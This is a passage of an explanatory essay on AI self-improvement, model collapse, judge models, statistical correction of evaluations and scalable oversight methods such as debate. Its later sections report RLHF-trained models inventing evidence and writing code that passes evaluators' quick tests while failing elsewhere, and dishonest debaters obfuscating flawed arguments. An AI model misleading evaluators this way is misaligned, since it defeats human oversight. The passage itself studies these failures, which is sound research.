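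The results varied a lot between models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained with its own grades and to 30.6% with true answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it graded its own solutions and could revise them, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The two Gemma runs differed in more than the source of the grades, because the self-graded run allowed up to four rounds of revision while the other used true answers only to filter first attempts. Even so, this is the study's best evidence that stronger models may need less outside help with puzzles of this kind. Training on mathematics and science questions, including some without checkable answers, helped the 4-billion-parameter model much less. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another, and did not improve on a third.

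Qi and colleagues conclude that the loop mostly sharpens the model, making it more likely to give answers it could already find. Over three rounds, Pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while Pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. But Pass@32 is a poor measure of what the model can solve here, because random guessing often succeeds. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. With equal numbers of puzzles of each size, 32 random guesses per puzzle would solve about 60% of the test. On a mathematics test where guessing is much harder, Pass@32 stayed at 93.8%, where it had little room to rise. These figures are consistent with sharpening but don't rule out that the model learned something new.

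Sharpening may also occur when the feedback comes from outside the model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training with true answers raised accuracy on single attempts, but that the original models solved more problems than the trained ones when both had many attempts. A reward based on the answer key still only selects among answers that the model produces.

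### Too few clues to find the rule

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, offer a cleaner contrast. They chose 48 simple programs, each of which produces a sequence of zeros and ones, from a list of 11,250. A learner saw the first eight digits of a sequence, looked for programs on the list that fit, and predicted what came later. It then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. The researchers compared three sources for that digit:

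- **Closed loop:** the learner's currently chosen program supplied it.
- **Random check:** the true sequence supplied it, at a random position.
- **Active check:** the true sequence supplied it, at the position where the best remaining programs disagreed most.

The closed loop ended with an accuracy of 0.538 on later digits, about where it began and close to the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. Accuracy reached 0.990 with random checks and 1.000 with active checks. The learner found the right program for 2.1% of the sequences in the closed loop, 87.5% with random checks and all of them with active checks. In all three conditions, the learner's program fitted every digit it had accepted, so the fit did not indicate which learner was improving.

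Most of these results follow from simple counting. Picking one program out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and eight digits supply at most eight. A digit that the chosen program generates can never count against that program, just as Roxanne's readings could never count against her gauge. Adding 14 true digits gives the learner up to 22 bits, which is more than enough. The experiment illustrates well why a closed loop can't recover missing facts, but no reasonable theory of self-improvement predicted that a closed loop would recover them.

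The paper's subtitle makes a much broader claim: "Self-improvement and Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can foresee.) The 48-sequence experiment didn't use a language model, and Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their claim about large language models "supported only by analysis". They therefore also tested 26 language models on predicting the next digit in sequences from another list of programs. The models did not predict like an ideal reasoner that considers every program on the list and gives more weight to shorter ones. But the test involved no training, so it can't show whether the models would improve in a closed loop or with outside checks.

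The broad meaning of "symbolic model synthesis" further weakens the subtitle. Zenil and colleagues use the term for any building and testing of explicit rules, programs or equations, including by a neural network. They also write that two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, already include it. If so, the condition in the subtitle is at least partly met, and the paper gives no reason to think that self-improvement is far off. The paper better supports its narrower thesis that a system does not improve merely by learning to reproduce its own output, and needs some independent criterion for choosing which changes to keep.

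### When an interpreter supplies the answers

A model can set its own problems and still get feedback from outside itself, as Absolute Zero showed with Python. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) uses a similar method but trains the model directly on the correct outputs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes short programs in the language Lua and makes four predictions of what each will print. If any prediction is wrong, the program joins a training pool along with the output that the Lua interpreter produced by running it, and the model learns to give that output. The interpreter supplies the correct answer even when all four predictions are wrong, whereas a majority vote or an answer-key reward can reinforce only answers the model has already produced.

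The pool grew to 300, 900 and finally 2,100 programs over three rounds. Each round trained the original model afresh on the whole pool. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four repetitions rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after successive rounds. Schröder had specified in advance that every round should bring a clear improvement, and the first did not, so the experiment failed that criterion on this exam.

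It passed on an earlier exam of 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict in four attempts. In a later run, the original model got 12 of them right, and the trained models got between 192 and 241. This suggests that training added new abilities but doesn't prove it, because the original model could fail four times on a program it can sometimes predict. A model that is right one time in ten will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time.

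Schröder also tested whether it mattered that each round's model set the next round's problems. The original model, trained once on 2,100 problems it had set itself, scored 14.6%. This was 2.1 points lower than after the three rounds, a difference that could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the interpreter's answers, and the study doesn't show that improved models set more useful problems. The same loop didn't improve results on tasks from real software projects or for a larger 27-billion-parameter model.

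### Model collapse

The methods above take a model that has already learned from human text and train it further on selected answers. But as generated text spreads online, the text that future models first learn from may include the output of earlier models. When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, the result can be *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety.

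Let Q be the distribution of one model's outputs and R that of its successor. Training the successor to predict samples from Q minimises

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which the successor can't change, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimum is at R = Q. As Zenil and colleagues point out, the best possible result of such training is a perfect copy.

A model trained on a limited sample of its own outputs loses variety on average. Let V be the probability that two outputs drawn at random differ. If the next generation adopts the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, the expected value of V falls to (1 − 1/N)V. With N = 100, each generation loses 1% of its variety on average, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. Rare outputs disappear first, because they are the most likely to be missing from a sample, and an output missing from one sample can never return.

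In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found this decline in a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation, quality declined only slightly.

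Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people don't delete the old internet whenever a new model comes out. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model (linear regression), replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error after n generations is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

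1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times as large with replacement but at most about 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules also showed that accumulation avoided the collapse.

A model can converge on the real distribution even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation mixes a fraction α of the real distribution with the previous model's output, and ignore sampling error. Zenil and colleagues show that the model still converges if α falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If α falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on how much correction accumulates over all generations.

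Keeping real data prevents collapse, but it doesn't make synthetic data improve the model. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. Without a filter, performance declined on both tasks. Selecting the better examples with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier made mistakes. If half of the generated examples are correct and a verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted examples are correct.

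The source of the verifier's judgement still matters. A program can check the matrix solutions with arithmetic, but if the model filters its own summaries, the benefit depends on its generation-verification gap.

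## How well an evaluator can judge without known answers

A filter that accepts 80% of correct examples and 40% of wrong ones can improve a training set, but researchers have to measure those rates, usually by comparing the filter's verdicts with known answers. Often there are no known answers, or only a few hundred that took experts weeks to write, while a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output, can produce thousands of verdicts in an afternoon. Statisticians faced the same problem with doctors' judgments long before language models existed.

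### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked with five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic. Nobody had a record of the correct ratings. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the most common rating, and repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

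1. Treat the current guesses as correct, and estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of error.
2. Use those error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the doctors who seem to err less.

With three judges and yes-or-no questions, a little algebra shows why this can work. Suppose that judge 1 is right with probability p₁, whether the true answer is yes or no, and so on for the others, and that their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

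A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Now let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Then 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂. The three pairs give three such equations, and solving them for the first judge gives

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which requires no known answers, gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

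Combining judges also helps. If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. Any two of them agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

But if three judges are each right only 20% of the time, each pair also agrees 68% of the time, and their majority is right just 10.4% of the time. The formula gives c₁², so c₁ could be positive or negative. The probe that Burns and colleagues trained on a model's activations had the same ambiguity about which end of its scale meant "true". A handful of known answers would show which sign is correct, but people usually just assume that the judges do better than guessing. That assumption is reasonable for anaesthetists, but less so when the questions were chosen because they invite a common misconception.

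The assumption of independent errors is harder to do without. Three copies of a judge who is right 80% of the time always agree, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%, but their majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. A mixture of copies and independent judges can be worse still. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies, judge 3 is independent, and all are right 80% of the time. Judges 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with judge 3 on 68% of questions. The formula then rates the copies at 100% and judge 3 at 68%, so it underrates the only judge who could have corrected the others.

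### Honest reports and surprising answers

People may also report something other than what they think. A website that asks customers to rate products can't check whether a rating is sincere, and paying customers for agreeing with each other can reward lying. Suppose 95% of the products are good and a customer's impression is right 80% of the time. A customer with a bad impression should still conclude that the product is probably good and that the next customer has about a 70% chance of having a good impression, so she is more likely to match the next customer if she lies and gives a good rating.

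*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a solution called peer prediction. The website treats a customer's rating as a forecast of the next one. In this example, "bad" counts as a forecast that the next customer will say "bad" with a probability of 30%, and "good" as a forecast of 21%. The website then pays her by a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities earn the most on average. If the other customers are honest, she does best by being honest too. To work out these forecasts, the website needs the 95% and 80% figures, which it must get from another source. The scheme also has other stable outcomes, such as everyone always saying "good", in which case nobody gains by saying anything else.

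Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) avoids the need for those figures by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. The score for an answer includes the term

log (x / y)

where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the average share they predicted (a geometric mean). It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected.

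*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used this idea to choose between answers. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose that 65% of people say yes, but on average people predicted that 75% would. Then 35% say no, compared with a predicted 25%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though the majority rejected it.

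The method found the right answer, Harrisburg, because some respondents had learned it. If none had, nothing in the predictions would have pointed to Harrisburg. A sincere report can also be inaccurate. For language models, this second problem matters more than the first, because two copies of a model can predict each other's answers almost perfectly and both be wrong.

### When witnesses share their errors

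C. I. Lewis remarked that several unreliable witnesses can together be convincing if they independently tell the same story. The philosopher Erik Olsson starts from this remark in *Against Coherence* (2005) and argues that agreement supports a story only when the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone.

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the guilty one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

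0.1 × 0.3² / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × (0.7/9)²) ≈ 62%,

and with three witnesses it is 86%. This is much better than any of them manages alone, because independent mistakes rarely land on the same innocent person. If the witnesses merely pick names at random, their agreement leaves the probability at 10%. If the others repeat what the first one said, it stays at 30%, just as recalling one thermometer reading many times leaves the technician no better informed.

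Language models' errors are not independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options of a four-option question, that figure would be 33%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

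Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models would show:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right on 80% of five-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/4 = 65%. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their top choices.

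The researchers then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation remained significant for every judge, at between 0.35 and 0.65. The adjustment isn't perfect, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions may differ from accuracy in free text. The likely cause of the correlation is that a judge without a key compares each answer with its own, so a model that shares its mistakes gets credit for them.

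Using several judges removes less of this error than it would if the judges erred independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 cases in which a separate grading model went wrong on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make all the graders look wrong together. Mixed panels can still be useful. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge did.

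### Consistency checks

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, we know today that at least one figure is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions like this in tasks where people can't supply reliable answers. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. In a legal task, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

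Such a check can even give a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question in two wordings that mean the same thing, and contradicts itself on 20% of the questions. Each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 10% of its answers are wrong. But the check gives no upper limit. A model that says "yes" to everything never contradicts itself in this test, and a forecaster who changes the figures to 70% and 30% passes whether or not it is likely to rain.

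Giving the same verdict every time doesn't show that a judge is accurate either, since a judge that ignored the text would pass every test of stability. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also reports on two small judge models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), other researchers have found that judges can be stable under edits that should make no difference, yet fail to respond to edits that should.

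Checking an answer for internal consistency can miss many of its errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports an experiment at the company Hosho that used answers language models had written from retrieved passages, with the errors marked by people. A judge model looked for errors without seeing the passages. Adding a program that looked for contradictions within each answer cut false complaints from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but it also cut the share of marked errors found from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the passages without contradicting anything else in the answer.

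One of these answers was that the passages gave no way to work out the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It was cautious and well written, and the judge found nothing wrong with it in three attempts without the passages. When the judge was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

### What a judge needs to see

Giving a judge a reference answer might help more than using a larger model as the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 business and finance questions with full solutions. Each took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They corrected 15 of those 40 references, which were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

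Six models then each answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 responses. The financial professionals marked the responses to their own questions. Five of the models also served as judges. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the judges agreed with the people. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses, with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not. It therefore judged worst on the questions where its own answer would have misled a user. Every judge improved when given human-written references. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with these references than GPT-4o could without them.

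Krumdick and colleagues also tried other references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average agreement was 0.69 when evaluators had human-written references, 0.46 when they had none, and 0.21 when they had references that people had deliberately made wrong. It was 0.61 when they had GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct. So most of the benefit seems to come from knowing that the reference is right, and a model can do much of the work of writing references.

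Even a correct reference answer doesn't help if the judge disregards it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them, but the judges often graded by what they already believed. The replaced answers were artificial, and a person might hesitate over them too. But a reference is most valuable when the judge's belief is wrong, and in those cases a correct reference will also look wrong to the judge.

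A judge needs the source document to evaluate text that summarises or draws on it. Kumar and colleagues gave three judge models 1,100 claims and asked whether a source document supported each one. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, where guessing would score 50%, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Without the document, the best model did hardly any better than the others, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

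The judge scored 76.9% on news summaries when it had the original article, but only 61.8% when it also had a good human-written summary as a reference. It started to reject accurate sentences because the human summary had left those facts out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference raised the score from 64.5% to 91.9%, more than the background text did. So a reference seems to help when it contains the only acceptable answer, and may mislead when it is one of many.

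Following a poorly informed judge's advice can also make responses worse. In one test, a model's responses met 84% of the requirements in its instructions, such as a minimum length. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. Revising without any advice raised the figure from 84% to 87%. The harm was nearly as large in a more realistic case, where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements. Kumar and colleagues' results call for some caution, because only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand, and they kept those predictions in private records that outsiders can't check.

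### What high agreement allows

Developers often justify using a judge model by citing how often it agrees with people. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this figure guarantees little about a model's score.

Let b be the true share of correct answers, p the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's score differs from the true one by

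(1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

A judge raises a model's score when it accepts wrong answers and lowers it when it rejects correct ones. These errors cancel if they are equally common, but they may all go in one direction. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the judge is right about 85% of its answers. The model would score 85% if the judge's only errors were accepting wrong answers, and 55% if its only errors were rejecting correct ones.

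With 85% agreement, the judge's bias can be as large as 15 points in either direction and can differ between models. Without further information, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing a correct ranking would require agreement above 99%.

Bias of this kind does occur. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge model with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and found these percentages:

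| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, yet the judge gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1% and the people gave it 72.0%. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the people accepted and the judge rejected, often because the answers were accurate but less specific than the judge required.

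A judge can even rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. A model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so it scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it scores 85%. A perfect model would score 80%.

Real models are not so neatly nested. When Dorner and colleagues scored the top ten models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using Llama-3-70B's answers as the key, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Llama-3-70B was 79% accurate. In another test, an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random kept the ranking almost intact. Random errors pull all the scores towards the middle without changing their order. Whether a judge makes the same errors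 as the models can therefore matter more than how many errors it makes.

### Correcting the judge with a few labels

Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from its chatbot and can afford to have experts check 200. The judge model marks 85% of the 10,000 as correct. On the 200 the experts check, the judge marks 84% as correct and the experts mark 78%. The judge appears to overestimate accuracy by six points, so a better estimate for the whole set is 85 − 6 = 79%.

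This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. The estimate is

average of t over the large set + average of (s − t) over the labelled set,

where s is the ground-truth score of an answer (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and t is the judge's score. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample. A bad judge only makes it less precise.

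The method also shows how much the judge is worth. Suppose that judge scores are unlimited, so that the judge's overall average T is known exactly, and that people have labelled n answers. Dorner and colleagues use a version that adjusts how far to rely on the judge:

estimate = average(s) − λ(average(t) − T),

with both averages over the labelled answers. If the judge gives these answers higher scores than usual, they are probably an unusually good sample, and the estimate moves down to allow for that. The correction is zero on average, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Its variance is

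[V(s) − 2λC(s,t) + λ²V(t)] / n

where V is variance and C covariance. This is smallest when λ = C(s,t)/V(t), and then equals

V(s)(1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between s and t. The labels alone would give V(s)/n. Using the judge is therefore like multiplying the number of labels by

1 / (1 − r²).

This saving factor is 1.33 when r = 0.5, about 2 when r = 0.7, and about 5.3 when r = 0.9. More judge scores can't raise it further. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scores and a random sample, no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the scores depend on the question.

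### Why the saving stops at two

The judge is most needed for a new model that may be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers, r² can't exceed 1/2, so using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels. This limit holds for any agreement rate of at least 50%.

For example, if 80 of 100 answers are correct, the judge makes at least 20 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 20 wrong answers along with 20 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right.

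In general, let f be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, g the share that the judge rejects, and z the share that are wrong and that it rejects. Its mistakes are the wrong answers it misses (f − z) and the correct answers it rejects (g − z). Since these add up to at least f,

(f − z) + (g − z) ≥ f, and so z ≤ g/2.

Among judges whose scores tend to rise with the true ones, the correlation is highest when the judge catches every wrong answer (z = f) and rejects as many correct ones (g = 2f). Then

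r² = (f − 2f²)² / [f(1 − f) × 2f(1 − 2f)] = (1 − 2f) / (2 − 2f),

and the saving factor is 1/(1 − r²) = 2(1 − f), or twice the model's accuracy. It approaches 2 as the model approaches perfection, but never reaches it while there are still errors to find.

Measuring a score near 80% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,600 labels, because 2√(0.8 × 0.2/1600) = 0.02. Under the general limit, a judge no more accurate than the model could at best halve this to 800. The more exact formula gives a reduction by a factor of 1.6 at this score, so the company would still need about 1,000 labels.

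The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They report that the gain rarely exceeded 50% in earlier uses of the method.

### Where more is possible

The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of 4. In the legal comparison above, the judge disagreed with people on 11.7% of answers, while GPT-4o got 28% wrong. The four percentages in the table give an r of about 0.76, so using the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 2.3. The judge was much too strict, but its judgments can still be useful once people have measured how strict it is.

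A judge can also give a probability instead of a plain verdict. This raised the savings on MMLU, though the savings factor stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

Another option is to accept some bias to reduce random error, since the limit covers only unbiased estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, using the labelled answers to confine the error rates to a plausible range. If a small labelled sample suggests that the judge catches between 70% and 85% of failures, the method excludes 40%, even if that would fit the unlabelled data slightly better. The method reduced average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. Squared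 error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

All these corrections move the judge's score towards the labels, whether or not the labels are right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may be unreliable, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases. Krumdick and colleagues' three annotators had reference solutions, but all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to human judges. If a model is more accurate than the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers, the votes can at most double the value of the ground truth, however many people vote.

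## Overseeing AI work that people cannot check directly

Experts can usually label an answer correctly when they can work it out themselves. Their labels are less reliable for a ten-thousand-line program or a paper in an unfamiliar field, where they may have to approve or reject work without being able to find all its mistakes. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

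A person's approval brings in information from outside the model, but mainly about the person. A reader's answer is ground truth about whether she liked a story, but her approval of a program is only a proxy for whether the program is correct. A model trained on her approval can learn to exploit her mistakes, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's errors.

### Training for approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a chatbot against a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

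In one task, a model received a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In another task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers compared the evaluators' answers with those of readers who had no time limit, and the students' verdicts with the results of an average of 34 tests per program.

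For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made the evaluators much worse at telling:

| | Reading, verdict reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
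| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

With the verdict reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming reward went to programs that passed the two easiest tests, mimicking students in a pilot study who tried two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs, and its code was harder to read. Nobody had asked for this behavior, and a probe that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly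 in another model did no better than chance at detecting it.

The experiment used small models and evaluators who were in a hurry. It shows that quick approval can become much less reliable once a model has been trained to get it. It doesn't rule out human judgement as ground truth, because the careful verdicts also came partly from people.

Later work has found other weaknesses in approval. *RLHS* (2025) reports that users in an online marketplace study became significantly less satisfied with an RLHF-trained model once they saw the outcomes of their choices. Their earlier ratings were what Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement", whereas a grounded reward would depend on the outcomes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and explain why. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had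 chosen, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person praised the swapped response for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The original choices may still have been sound, but asking people for their reasons is evidently a poor way to check.

### Breaking the work into parts

Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page report concluding that a company's accounts are in order. Nobody has time to check it all, but an assistant can confirm in a minute that one invoice matches one entry in the ledger. *Task decomposition* means dividing the work into pieces this small, having people or AI systems check each one, and combining the results.

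People then verify only the pieces and have to assume that the pieces cover everything that matters. That assumption is wrong if, for example, no piece covers a subsidiary with hidden debts. Small error rates also compound. If the conclusion needs 50 pieces to be right, and reviewers judge each one correctly 98% of the time with independent errors, they judge all 50 correctly only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

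Some work may not divide into easy pieces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, however finely someone divided the task. Evaluating the pieces would still require an understanding of string theory. Dividing the work helps when each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and how often that is true of research is an open question.

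### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each system earns a reward for winning, which gives it a reason to point out the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a software project. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only which version the company runs, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

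A debate can narrow down a disagreement quickly. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, they can compare their intermediate results at the halfway point. If those match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After twenty halvings, the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that such debaters can help a judge with limited computing power settle far harder problems than the judge could alone.

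The human verifies only the last, narrow claim. The proof assumes that people judge such claims correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest debater can always find the other's mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and an honest one may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob knows that it isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob has to challenge one of these claims. Only one is false, and he can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

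Here Bob could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. A dishonest debater can then split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can locate the flaw, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They report that such arguments arose unprompted in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier fix required the debater to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

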